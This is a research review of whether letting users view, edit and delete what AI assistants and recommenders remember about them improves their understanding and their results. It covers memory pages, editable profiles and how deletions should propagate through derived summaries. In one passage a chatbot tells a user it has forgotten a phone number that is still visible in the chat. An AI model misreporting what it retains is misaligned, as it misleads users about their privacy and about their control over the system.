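The measure is also a problem, because participants rated statements such as "The system's memory state was always clear to me" and no question had a right answer. A rule like "keep health out of memory" is probably easier to understand than a list of entries an assistant chose. Participants said the categories made later decisions predictable. This is plausible, and Xu and colleagues could have tested it by showing people new messages and asking which ones FENCE would keep out of memory.

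How people used the ordinary version is more informative. Only three of the 15 found the memory page by themselves, even though the task was to manage what the assistant remembered. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. As with Tutor3's link, most people didn't get to the page, so it couldn't improve their mental models.

One of the three who did find it understood the situation particularly well. This participant saw the memory entries as inferences from the chat, not a full account of what the AI might retain, and so deleted both the entries and the conversation, but was still unsure whether the AI could use the content. That doubt would often be justified with a commercial assistant. However, a person who understands this much might give a lower rating on a questionnaire about clarity than someone who thinks one click deletes everything.

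### Does visible memory help?

A pilot by Yan, Fischer and Clos, whose abstract appears in ACM's *CUI '25* (2025), comes closest to isolating the effect of a display. They compared a chatbot without memory, one with memory, and one with memory that people could inspect as a graph. People rated the chatbot with memory alone lower than the one without it, but ratings improved when they could also see the memories.

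The comparison between the second and third versions is the right one for a question about viewing. But people rated how likeable, intelligent and safe the chatbot seemed, so the ratings don't show whether they knew what it had stored. An attractive but inaccurate graph might also have raised the ratings. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

An assistant can also reveal its memory by mentioning a user's earlier remarks. *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) reports a three-week study in which 169 people talked to a chatbot about flossing. With some people, the chatbot never referred explicitly to what they had said before, while with others it quoted them word for word. The study was much larger than FENCE's, but it examined how people perceived the chatbot and how much they worried about privacy. A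 quoted remark shows users that the chatbot has kept that remark, but not what else it has kept.

The table lists what each study varied and measured. "Explanation" means information about how the system reasons or decides, beyond the contents of its user model.

| Study | What differed between the versions | Measure of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor3 | Nothing; everyone could view, edit and get explanations | Tasks with right answers |
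| Kulesza and colleagues (2012) | Explanation | Questions about the recommender |
| Kulesza and colleagues (2015) | Explanation and editing together | Questions about the program |
| Mitrovic and Martin | Viewing | None for the tutor itself; the outcomes concerned learning and self-assessment |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing; interviews only | People's own descriptions |
| Yan and colleagues | Memory, and viewing it | None; ratings of the chatbot |
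| Xu and colleagues | Standing rules with explanations | Self-ratings |

The studies that tested understanding properly used older systems, and the clearest gains came when people received an explanation. None of the assistant studies both compares people who can view the model with people who can't and gives them a test they could fail. A list of memories probably helps people more if it also shows what each entry does, but this is an extrapolation from studies of systems that chose music or sorted messages.

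### When a control makes people too confident

A memory page might worsen people's understanding of the assistant. If it shows only part of the information the assistant uses, as ChatGPT's summary may, people could form a mistaken picture and be more confident in it.

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues gave some people working settings for an experimental social media feed and gave others settings that changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves.

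Self-blame is a particular worry for memory controls. Suppose the woman corrects her entry and still gets vegetarian restaurants. Because she trusts the control, she may assume she worded the correction badly. She will then keep rewriting it without suspecting that the assistant is using an old chat, and her mental model of the system will get worse.

*Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), points to a more serious drawback. In one of their experiments, students answered sensitive questions for a profile. Some learned that the researchers would publish the profile, and others that there was only a 50% chance of publication. Students in the second group faced a lower risk but were less willing to answer. The researchers attributed this to a loss of control, because chance now decided whether the students' answers would be published. More generally, they argued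 that people who feel in control of releasing information reveal more of it and think too little about what others may do with it later.

By the same logic, a person with a well-designed memory page might tell an assistant more about her health. She controls the entry on the page but not the logs, the original chat or the conclusions the assistant draws from it, so she could end up more exposed than if she had no control.

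Comments from FENCE's participants give some support to this concern. One person saw the system detect sensitive information as expected and felt that "there's no point in me following up further". Another felt "much safer". But Xu and colleagues tested FENCE's small model on 1,300 messages and found that it missed about 18% of the category labels they had assigned. FENCE might still protect many of those conversations, because a message can fall into several categories and a later message may trigger the rule. Even so, someone who has stopped checking won't notice when it fails. CJR (2026) reported in April that researchers had found users have less control over chatbots' memory than technology companies suggest.

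People who have no display also hold false beliefs, which weakens this argument. Zhang's interviewees disagreed about whether memory outlasts a conversation, and some of them must have been wrong about ChatGPT. A partial display might correct the worst errors even if it introduces smaller ones. For example, someone who finds ten entries about herself learns that the assistant keeps entries.

People also couldn't easily tell which posts a setting should have added to or removed from Vaccaro's feed, so a random change could pass for a real one. Many effects of memory are easier to see. If an assistant showed the woman her restaurant lists from before and after the correction side by side, and the control had done nothing, both lists would be equally vegetarian. This comparison wouldn't work as well for an entry like "prefers a warm tone", but it would work for many of the errors people most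 want to fix.

Disclosing more isn't always a mistake. People tell assistants private things because they need help with them, and several of the incidents in Xu and colleagues' survey began with a request for medical, legal or relationship advice. If someone asks about a symptom because she can keep the question out of memory, she benefits if the control works, but she can be harmed if it covers less than she thinks.

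Users don't always believe that a control works. One participant in the FENCE study asked the ordinary version of the chatbot to forget a phone number, received confirmation, and immediately asked it to recall the number. The chatbot claimed not to remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

Another participant proposed a better test, opening a new chat and asking about both a protected conversation and an ordinary one. If the assistant recalled only the ordinary one, the protection had probably worked. If it recalled neither, the person would know that the question was a poor test of memory. But these participants had already had an unpleasant experience with an assistant's memory and were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, so they had more reason than most people to be this careful.

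A warning that the display is incomplete is easy to add, and honesty requires one, but it may not be enough. OpenAI already gives such a warning. The people who doubted that they could influence Tutor3 had a page in front of them that plainly said they could. A warning that memory may include other material is also hard to act on, because it doesn't tell users where to look.

The argument that these tools give users false confidence seems strongest when the display omits a lot or nobody can check what the controls do. That is a reason for companies to make memory pages more complete and show what an edit changes. It would be a weak reason to remove the pages, because although that would end the false confidence, users would also lose their best chance of finding an error.

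### An experiment that would answer the question

No published experiment appears to have randomly given some users access to what an assistant remembers about them and then tested how well they understood the system. Xu and colleagues review research on how people manage assistant memory and describe no such study, but this literature is growing quickly, and one may well exist or be under way.

It would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit several hundred people to use the same assistant for a month, with the same memory system running underneath. They would need a research version or a company's cooperation, since anyone with an ordinary account can open its memory page. They could then assign people at random to five groups:

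1. No memory page.
2. A memory page in the settings, which nobody mentions.
3. A guided look at their own memories, without editing.
4. The same guided look, with editing.
5. Editing, plus an explanation of which entries affected each reply.

Comparing the third group with the first would show the effect of viewing. Comparing the fourth with the third would show what editing adds, and comparing the fifth with the fourth would show what explanation adds. These comparisons would separate the effects of three features that the 2015 study of message sorting combined.

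The second group is there because availability and use are different things. For the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If viewing improves scores by half a standard deviation, 63 people per group would be enough. But suppose only one person in five finds the page unprompted, as in the FENCE study. The average effect of having the page would then be about a tenth of a standard deviation, and detecting it would take some 1,570 people per group. A small study that merely switched on a memory page could easily find nothing, even if the page helped everyone who opened it.

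At the end of the month, everyone would close the page and take the three tests: recognising what the assistant had stored, matching replies to the entries behind them, and predicting the results of edits. The list of stored items should include inferences as well as things people said, because people can recognise their own statements without having looked at the page. Researchers would edit copies of each account so that the groups without editing could also take the prediction test.

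For each answer $i$, participants would also give their confidence $c_i$, from 0 to 1. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their overconfidence is

$$O = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)$$

where $n$ is now the number of answers. If people with a memory page were more confident but no more often correct, $O$ would rise, and critics of partial displays would have their evidence. If both confidence and accuracy rose by the same amount, $O$ would stay where it was. Researchers could examine the problem directly by giving some people a page that left out a fifth of the entries, and telling them about it afterwards.

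The groups with a page should then repeat part of the test with the page open. Kay expected people to look at their models rarely, so it may not matter much whether they can recall the contents a month later. They do need to be able to trace a bad reply to its cause. A participant could receive a restaurant list based on a false belief and have five minutes to find and correct that belief. Someone might fail the closed test and pass this one.

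Testing people again after the company changes the system would also be useful. A user who fully understood ChatGPT's saved list could have kept the same mental model while OpenAI added chat history and then the memory summary, and by then would have been wrong about most of what ChatGPT could use.

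## Do people use these controls, and does editing improve the results?

People who understand a memory page well may still never open it, and people who edit it often may get worse results. Researchers have measured both use and results, mainly in news, film and video recommenders, because these systems log every edit and their ranked lists are fairly easy to score.

### How many people edit

*Co-Authoring the Self* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-week trial of an editable profile on the film recommendation website MovieLens in spring 2025. A language model summarised each person's ratings in three short texts about recent favourites, long-term likes and long-term dislikes. A prominent button on the home page led to the summary, and a pop-up announced it at the first login.

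Of 1,775 active users, 216 (12%) edited their summary at least once, 96 of them more than once. Some of the other 1,559 may have read the summary without editing it, but Sun and colleagues don't count them separately from people who never opened it. The edited text influenced the next version of the summary but never reached the recommender, so editing couldn't improve anyone's film recommendations.

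Two small laboratory studies from the University of Pittsburgh suggest that people are more likely to edit their profile when it is already on the screen. In *NewsMe* (Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky, 2007), 20 students used a news recommender that kept the profile behind a "My Profile" link. Four changed their profile in one stage of the study and three in the next. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested a recommender called YourNews that displayed the profile beside the headlines. Eight of the ten students changed it, making 55 changes in total. The comparison is rough because the NewsMe profile listed articles, while the YourNews profile listed single words, which students could remove with one click.

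Visits to a chat assistant's memory page don't capture all use of these controls, because people can also ask the chatbot to forget something. Nearly half the participants in the FENCE study did this.

### Does low use mean that people don't want control?

If seven out of eight people ignore an editing tool after a pop-up tells them about it, a company could reasonably decide to spend its money on something else. Kay answers that people need access when they choose to take control, even if they rarely do.

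If people don't want control, making it easier to find should hardly change how much they use it. The Pittsburgh studies suggest a larger effect, but they are far too small to settle the question. People also can't reject a control they don't know about, and most of the Facebook users in Pew's survey hadn't known about their list of interests.

The MovieLens result is harder to explain, since the button was prominent. Part of the explanation is that editing didn't affect recommendations. People may also have wanted to read about themselves more than they wanted to edit. In a survey before the trial, many of the 266 people who gave complete answers asked for summaries of their taste and reasons for recommendations, both of which are things to read.

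Perhaps most people simply have nothing to correct. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the editable interests that Meta shows on Instagram and Facebook. When 393 users rated 7,261 of the interests, they called about 88.5% accurate. That is a good result, but if the errors were spread evenly, the chance of finding at least one in a list of ten would be

$$1 - 0.885^{10} \approx 0.71$$

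So most people would have something to correct, though they might not care enough to do it.

Harambam (2019) lends some support to Kay's view, suggesting that merely being able to control a recommender might remove most of people's concerns. If so, a log of edits would miss much of the benefit. But this is a conjecture, and people in Vaccaro's experiment were also more satisfied when given settings that did nothing, so reassurance is weak evidence that a control works. In SIDN fonds' *Recommendation avatars give news algorithms a face*, Harambam also calls the ways platforms let people influence their algorithms generally poor.

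Low use is therefore weak evidence that people don't want control. Kay's argument is also weak, because no usage figure, however low, could count against it. It would be more useful to know how many people tried to change their profile just after getting a result they disliked, and how many succeeded. The 12% figure from MovieLens doesn't separate these people from those who were happy with their results.

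### When editing made the news worse

Ahn and colleagues expected editing to improve recommendations. Students in their study played analysts collecting stories about school shootings and contaminated food. Each student used the editable version of YourNews for one topic and a version with a hidden profile for the other.

YourNews built a profile from the 100 most heavily weighted words in the articles a student had opened, then ranked new articles by how closely their words matched the profile. The editable version showed these words, with the most important in the largest type. It reranked the articles as soon as a student added or removed a word, which should have helped students notice their mistakes.

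The editable version did worse. In the second session, more than 90% of the ordinary version's top recommendations were relevant, while the editable version's top 20 averaged about 71% across the ten students. Of the stories the students collected themselves, 87% were relevant with the ordinary version and 75% with the editable one. They also missed more of the main events when using the editable version. On food contamination, they covered 60% of the events, compared with 75% with the ordinary version.

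One student removed 15 words and added one, and only 30% of their top 20 recommendations were relevant. In the ordinary version, 95% of the same student's recommendations were relevant, even though they were on the topic that YourNews generally handled less well. For the two students who changed nothing, 94% and 100% of the recommendations were relevant.

More edits were associated with worse recommendations on both topics, but the pattern depends heavily on that one student, who edited heavily. Among the five people who could edit their school-shootings profile, each edit was associated with a drop of about four percentage points. Without that student, the drop is about two points. Some people may also have edited more because their recommendations were already bad.

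Ahn and colleagues estimate that removing a word did about four times as much harm as adding one. They tried different weights for removals and chose the one that made the weighted number of edits best match the results. With five people per topic, the estimate is only weak evidence that removals are riskier.

The results from NewsMe are less clear. Overall, the versions with and without editing did not differ significantly. In the first stage where students could edit, the two who made the most changes had the worst recommendations for their topics. In the next stage, their recommendations were still the worst, but only by a small margin.

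*User Involvement in Automatic Filtering* (Wærn, 2004) had already studied edited news profiles, but edits took effect only after a delay. According to Ahn and colleagues, it found that people could improve a poor or incomplete profile but usually damaged a good one, and that they couldn't tell good profiles from bad ones. Ahn and colleagues had hoped that immediate feedback would solve this, but concluded that their students probably couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones either. On average, students liked the editable version slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

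In *Can readers understand their profiles?*, Rudström and Waern (2005) found that software filtered articles better when people described their interests at the start. The benefit lasted even after the software had learned from their feedback. But when people changed a profile that the software had already learned, filtering did not improve. People's ratings of a profile did not correlate with how well it worked.

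Editing can also help when people know exactly what they are looking for. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Koenemann and Belkin in which a search engine suggested extra words for a query. People did 15% better when they could see and change those words. Searchers usually know what a query is for, but a 100-word profile has to work for articles that haven't been written yet.

### How a sensible edit can hurt

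The words in a YourNews profile were statistical clues, so a useful word could look odd. In one profile, the two most important words were "coli" and "spinach". Someone who didn't recognise "coli" as part of "E. coli" might remove it as a mistake and lose the best clue to stories about food poisoning.

People can also add words that are too broad. Someone might naturally add "school" to a profile about school shootings, thinking of only one meaning, but the word also matches stories about exam results, football teams and bus timetables. The software, by contrast, had learned from whole articles which combinations of words were useful.

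Other edits describe the person someone would like to be. A man who adds "opera" and removes "celebrity gossip" may keep reading the gossip and skipping the opera reviews. According to Meta's figures, when people rejected an interest, 41% of the time it reflected content they had viewed without being personally interested in it. Removing such an interest can make the software worse at predicting what they will watch.

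Some of the edits students made in YourNews may have been more useful than the scores indicated. The students complained that it kept recommending news they already knew, and Ahn and colleagues think some of them removed words to get rid of those stories. The scoring counted a repeated story as relevant, so an edit that removed repeats would have lowered the score.

### Profiles in plain language

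Sentences are easier to judge than a cloud of word fragments. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues proposed in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) that recommenders should represent people in text "short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly". One part of the software would write the text from ratings or past behaviour, and another would use it to choose items. Because the choices would be based on this text, it could also be used to give genuine explanations of them.

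This idea had earlier, simpler versions. In 2019, Balog and colleagues explored filling sentence templates with tags, the keywords that users attach to films, according to *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024). LACE, a system by Mysore and colleagues (2023), used a small set of readable concepts instead of sentences. According to *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024), LACE lets people select or deselect concepts to change their recommendations directly.

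Recommenders can use readable profiles without losing much accuracy. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies of plain-language profiles have found that they perform as well as existing recommenders, and sometimes better. They may be especially useful for new users, who have little history for other methods to learn from.

Ramos and colleagues tested the idea on reviews of films and hotels. A language model turned each person's reviews into a profile of at most 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A smaller model, GPT-2, then used the profile and an item's title to predict the person's rating from 1 to 5. For films, the square root of the average squared error was 0.94 stars. The error was 0.925 for a standard method that represents people as unreadable lists of numbers, so the written profiles were only slightly less accurate.

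To test edits, the researchers took 200 profiles that didn't mention a certain feature, such as comedy, and had a language model rewrite each one to say that the person liked it. The share of top-ten items with that feature rose for every feature they tried. Edits that added dislikes worked less well. Most reviews in the data were positive, so the model had seen few examples of what a dislike should do. No real users edited profiles in this test, and the researchers didn't check whether the new lists suited people better.

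### The 2026 reproduction

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) repeated the work in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* and got almost the same accuracy, with a typical error of 0.952 stars for films. They then tested edits in a different way, and the edits hardly affected the recommendations.

Researchers replaced a one-sentence profile of someone who liked romantic comedies with one of someone whose favourite genre was crime and mystery thrillers. The model then rated 110 romances, 110 action films and 110 crime films. Ratings rose by 0.086 stars for crime films and 0.059 for romances, a difference that was not statistically significant. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

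It helps to split a predicted rating into parts. For profile $p$ and film $i$,

$$\hat{y}_{p,i} = m + a_p + b_i + c_{p,i}$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is how generous the model expects this person to be, $b_i$ is how good it considers the film, and $c_{p,i}$ is how well the two match. For one person, $m$ and $a_p$ are the same for every film, so they can't affect the order. Only $c_{p,i}$ can move crime films above romances when someone's taste changes. It accounted for 4.1% of the variation in predicted ratings when the model saw only titles, and 16.1% when it also saw descriptions. The generosity term accounted for nearly half in both cases.

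Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training method. Every example came from a film that the person had chosen to watch and review, so the model was never trained on bad matches. The model could do well by learning that some people give high ratings and some films receive them.

The usual accuracy tests can hide this problem because in them, too, the model ranks only films the person chose. In a harder test, the model had to distinguish one film a person had liked from 99 the person had never reviewed. Guessing would score 0.5. The profile model scored 0.542 with titles and 0.510 with descriptions, while recommending popular films scored 0.697 and a conventional method trained to rank scored 0.806.

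These results don't completely overturn the earlier ones, since Ramos and colleagues edited full profiles and took their features from reviewers' own words. But they are a good reason not to assume that accurate predictions mean users have control. Mamie and van den Bergh still conclude that the profiles let users steer predictions, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that an edit mainly changed how generously the model predicted a person would rate. They suggest keeping the readable profile and training the recommender to rank.

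### Edits that reach the feed

Meta's system shows that plain-language edits can work. It stores edits separately from its own inferences and gives them priority, so a later inference can't silently undo them. If someone adds "painting", the system searches for painting videos, improves their chances in the ranking, and may reserve a few top positions for them.

Among people who viewed more than ten videos after adding interests, Instagram showed a matching video the same day for an average of 79.6% of those interests. Some of these matches would have appeared anyway, but the edits did have an effect. In a randomised experiment, turning off all special treatment of added interests lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Removing a topic was less reliable. In another experiment, stronger filtering reduced the reappearance of unwanted topics by 11.8% compared with the existing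 filter, so the existing filter was letting some through.

It is less certain whether people got better videos. They liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an interest they had declared, and 9.90% of the others. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds more often, by 1.6 percentage points, and spent 10% less time on each. People may have declared interests that they liked the idea of but didn't want to spend much time watching. It could equally be that the matching videos weren't very good. Guo and colleagues compared different videos shown to the same group of people, so their figures can't show which explanation is right.

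Comparing people who edit with people who don't is even less reliable. In the MovieLens trial, people who made one edit viewed 226% more films than those who made none, after adjustment for their earlier activity. The edits never reached the recommender, so better recommendations can't explain the difference. People who edit are probably keener to begin with. The same caution applies to di Sciascio and Brusilovsky's finding that a search tool beat a simpler one when people actively used all its controls.

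### Deleting a guilty pleasure

Suppose a news app scores each story based on one man's interests: celebrity gossip 5, cycling 4, politics 2 and music 1. He enjoys gossip, but is embarrassed to see it in his profile and deletes it. The app has four stories for him.

| Story | His enjoyment, from 0 to 3 | App's score before | App's score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film star's divorce | 3 | 5 | 0 |
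| A cycling race | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A budget vote | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| An opera review | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A common measure of a ranked list, which Mamie and van den Bergh also used, gives more credit for putting enjoyable items near the top. If $y_j$ is his enjoyment of the story in position $j$, the list scores

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{2^{y_j} - 1}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

Before the deletion, the divorce comes first and the list scores $7 + 1.89 + 0.5 + 0 = 9.39$, the highest possible score. Afterwards, the divorce drops to last and the list scores $3 + 0.63 + 0 + 3.01 = 6.65$. Dividing each score by the highest possible one gives a normalised score, which falls from 1.00 to 0.71.

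He deleted one entry, and the list's measured quality fell by 29%. The entry was accurate, and the app had correctly predicted what he would enjoy.

### Is accuracy the right yardstick?

The calculation treats enjoyment as the only thing he wants from the app. Suppose he is trying to spend less time on gossip, and we score each story by how much he would want it recommended. The divorce story now gets 0 instead of 3, and the other stories keep their values. By this measure, the original list scores 0.66 and the edited one scores 1.00, so the deletion is now an improvement, even though the lists and the formula are the same.

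Many tests of recommenders would not detect that improvement, because they score a list against what people chose or rated in the past. Someone who edits a profile to get away from old habits will therefore appear to have made it worse. *TEARS* (2024), another recommender based on editable text, found no established way to measure whether such edits work, so it simulated large corrections, small corrections and temporary instructions. Simulations can show that an edit changes the list as intended, but not whether the person likes the new list.

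People can have good reasons to give up some accuracy. A woman who has stopped drinking may not want wine recommendations, even if she is likely to click on them. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes DiscomfortFilter, a tool for such cases that builds an editable profile and lets people mask preferences that lead to unwelcome recommendations. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024) lists both protecting privacy and correcting errors as purposes of editable profiles. When someone deletes a true fact for privacy, a lower accuracy score may only show that the system has less information about them, as they intended.

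Accuracy is still a fair standard for YourNews, because the students had to find relevant stories and nobody asked them to give up relevance for anything else. They edited their profiles to find more relevant stories, and most of the evidence suggests that they found fewer. Accuracy is also the right standard for the woman who wants steakhouses back on her list, because her correction should lead to restaurants that suit her better.

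The man whose questions about low-salt recipes suggested heart trouble could forbid the assistant to draw conclusions about his health. He might then get saltier recipes, and he may reasonably prefer them to a medical guess in his profile. But he can only weigh that choice if he notices that the recipes have changed, and the students using YourNews apparently didn't notice when their recommendations got worse.

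## Which parts of the older design carry over to a language model?

Tutor3 could show a student exactly what would change if she gave a different answer in her profile, because an author had written a condition for every adapted passage. A language model that reads "the user is vegetarian" and then suggests restaurants follows no such condition. Other parts of the Sydney design carry over better because they depend less on how a program uses its beliefs about the user.

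The table applies the five checks from the Sydney systems to an assistant that stores its memories as text.

| Check | Older method | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | A viewer goes through every component | Yes, for anything the software stores as text |
| Provenance | The toolkit labels each piece of evidence as it arrives | With changes: the software has to keep links through every rewrite |
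| Use | A readable condition connects the belief to the result | No: the software can show what the model received, but not what the model did with it |
| Correction | The correction joins the evidence, with the user as its source | Yes, but the software also has to find other sentences that the correction affects |
| Effect of correction | A resolver gives the correction priority | With changes: the software has to settle conflicts before the model reads the memories |

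### Sentences in place of components

Personis could keep all the evidence about vegetarianism together because its programmers had created a component for it. An assistant's memories have no fixed vocabulary. One store might contain "doesn't eat meat", "loves her friend's lentil curry" and "asked about steakhouses in Leeds", with nothing to mark them as evidence on the same question.

Memories written as sentences are in some ways easier to read than the components of older user models. Users don't have to learn a term like "minuend", and a sentence can include a qualification that no designer foresaw, such as "cooks without meat when her friend is staying". Software can list sentences as easily as components, but the list won't include the unwritten beliefs that TalkTuner tried to display.

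*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype whose display matches the model's input. Parts of a chat become objects that the user can edit, delete, reorder or drag into another conversation. The user can also hide an object, which turns it grey and keeps it from the model. If the user has the model summarise several objects, clicking on the summary brings back the original conversation. Huang and colleagues left user studies to future work, so they have no evidence yet on whether the display helps.

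Free text makes corrections harder. If the woman who keeps getting vegetarian restaurants adds "eats meat again", the software has to find every older sentence that the change affects, and some of them won't mention meat. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this problem. When a person enters a new fact, the tool can highlight stored items that may conflict with it and explain why, before anyone edits anything. In one example, a student's memory list gains an investment in cryptocurrency, and the tool flags an entry about liking Warren Buffett's investment strategies. Buffett avoids cryptocurrencies, so the two may conflict, but a search for "crypto" would have missed the older entry.

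Twelve people used Semantic Commit and ChatGPT's Canvas editor to add facts to two lists of 30 items, one of them a set of ChatGPT-style memories about an invented student. Half of the participants always checked for conflicts before changing anything. Canvas missed every conflict in 18 cases, and in nine of these the participant accepted the result without checking further. Most participants said that Semantic Commit gave them more control, and the workload they reported did not differ significantly between the two tools.

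The tool catches more conflicts partly by raising more false alarms. On Vaithilingam and colleagues' own test lists, it found 1.6 times as large a share of the real conflicts as a model that read the whole list at once, but the share of its warnings that were correct was lower by about the same factor. People in early trials preferred this because they could skim past a false alarm but thought a missed conflict could be disastrous. The tool ran on GPT-4o, and current models would probably miss fewer conflicts with either method. The study can't show whether people would notice mistakes about themselves, since the memories described somebody else.

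### Links that survive rewriting

An assistant's software can record sources much as Personis did, by storing, with each memory, the identifiers of the messages behind it.

The Reflective Layer, the tool that Monteiro and colleagues used to show people inferences from their ChatGPT histories, links each extracted fact to its source message and each inference to the facts behind it. People could follow these links in a graph, browse the inferences by category, or start with the ones the software rated most sensitive. Participants used this evidence to decide what they would correct or restrict, but the study did not test whether a correction would last.

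Background rewriting can destroy such links. Suppose an assistant writes a new summary every night from the previous summary and the day's chats. After a month, a sentence may have been rewritten 30 times, and the software may have a record only of its coming from yesterday's summary. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, concludes that systems that lose detail when they condense memories have "already destroyed the lineage" that a thorough deletion would need to follow. The software could avoid this by writing each summary afresh from stored facts and linking every sentence to the facts it uses, but that would take more computing power than revising yesterday's text.

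A system built on a language model also has to work out which messages support which memory. Recording every message the model read is safe, but too broad to be much use. If the model lists its own sources, it may leave some out, a problem *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) identifies. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes Tether, a system in which a language model extracts the reasons for each memory from the dialogue. That model receives only a limited part of the store, so it could miss a reason recorded elsewhere.

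### Deleting one message

Suppose a different woman loses her job and asks an assistant for cheap recipes over the next few weeks. The assistant's software extracts two facts from her three messages, draws two inferences and writes a summary sentence. She later deletes the first message.

| Item | Text | What it rests on | After she deletes message 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | "I lost my job today. Can you suggest a cheap dinner?" | | Goes |
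| Message 2 | "I need a cheap packed lunch." | | Stays |
| Message 3 | "What's a cheap dinner for tonight?" | | Stays |
| Fact 1 | Has lost her job | Message 1 | Goes |
| Fact 2 | Wants cheap recipes | Any one of the three messages | Stays, because of messages 2 and 3 |
| Inference 1 | Is looking for work | Fact 1 | Goes |
| Inference 2 | Is short of money | Facts 1 and 2 together | The software has to recompute it from fact 2 |
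| Summary | "She is short of money while she looks for work, so suggest cheap meals." | Both inferences and fact 2 | The software has to withdraw and rewrite it |

The software should keep fact 2 because she has asked for cheap recipes twice more and never objected to getting them. Whether to keep "short of money" is less clear. Without the lost job as evidence, she might only be saving for a holiday, so the software should lower its confidence or drop the inference. It should withdraw the old summary at once, before writing a new one, because it still reveals that she is out of work. The new summary could be "Suggest cheap meals."

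A deleted fact can also survive in the wording of another item. If the assistant had stored fact 2 as "wants cheap recipes since losing her job", messages 2 and 3 would still support the part about recipes, and the lost job could survive with it. The software therefore has to check the whole sentence against the remaining messages. The assistant's replies can carry the fact into another chat too, for example if it answered message 2 with "Since you're between jobs". *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a definition of deletion that includes these later messages.

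The logic for doing this is decades old. Truth maintenance systems, which Doyle described in 1979, record the justifications for each belief. A justification is a set of premises that must all hold. In the simplest version, if $J(b)$ is the set of justifications for belief $b$, the system keeps $b$ only if

$$\exists\, j \in J(b) \text{ such that every premise in } j \text{ still holds}$$

Fact 2 has three justifications of one message each, so it is still supported if one is removed. Inference 2 has a single justification that depends on two facts, and it loses that justification when fact 1 is removed. The software then has to determine whether fact 2 alone is enough to support the inference.

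Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this approach to memories written as text. When new evidence replaces a memory, their software follows the links and marks dependent items as needing verification or as useful only for history. If someone moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the assistant can still use the old address to answer questions about the past, but it should check its restaurant suggestions again. The full system got 3 of 300 test questions wrong. Without the step that follows links, it got 11 wrong, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the links by hand, so the test did not measure how well the software could find them in text, which is hard.

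*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when software deletes only the original record. It gave an assistant an invented secret, let the software copy it into a summary, deleted the original and then asked for the secret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, revealed the secret in about two thirds of cases, and never did so in matched runs that had not included it. After the software removed or rebuilt every summary linked to the deleted record, the model never recovered the secret. This result depended on a complete set of links, which the benchmark provided.

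Even when the parts of the secret remained only in separate records, three different models reconstructed it between 62% and 99% of the time if they had a rule for combining the parts.

Deleting too much is also a mistake. *Stashbird* (Biringa, Yannul and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to delete part of a conversation, in 263 tests on long conversations. Removing only that part left behind every stored relation that had lost its support. Removing everything linked to it destroyed relations that still had support elsewhere, 481 times. The third method, Stashbird's own, checked for remaining support and made neither mistake.

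Stashbird has two weaknesses that would matter in the example. It records support as a plain set of sources, so if the software had linked "short of money" to all three messages, the inference would remain, supported by messages 2 and 3. It also leaves its running summary of the conversation unchanged, and that summary might still mention the lost job. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, treats how reliably memory systems in general can extend a deletion to everything derived from the deleted source as an open question.

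### From a memory to a reply

Software can record which memories it gave to a language model, but a memory can be in the input without affecting the answer. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, support making an AI agent's reasoning visible, but note that the benefits depend on whether the displayed reasoning matches the agent's internal process.

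Another approach lets people choose which memories the assistant uses. *Memolet* (Yen and Zhao, 2024) lays out pieces of a person's past conversations on a map. The person can group related pieces, merge two, enlarge one to give it more weight, or name particular ones in a request. The reply cites pieces of past conversation, and the person can remove one and regenerate the reply.

To test this, Yen and Zhao had 12 people do two tasks, such as planning a trip, with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. A day later, the participants did follow-up tasks that required them to reuse those conversations, once with Memolet and once with the ordinary chatbot. The median usability score was 91.67 out of 100 for Memolet and 41.67 for the chatbot. Task times did not differ significantly. The model was instructed to write the citations itself, and good usability scores can't establish that they were correct.

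The closest substitute for Tutor3's coloured text may be to hide one memory and ask again, as Memory Sandbox allows. Since a model's replies vary anyway, the software should do this several times. Let $q_1$ be the share of replies that include a steakhouse when the model sees the entry "vegetarian", and $q_0$ the share when it doesn't. The entry's effect is

$$\Delta = q_0 - q_1$$

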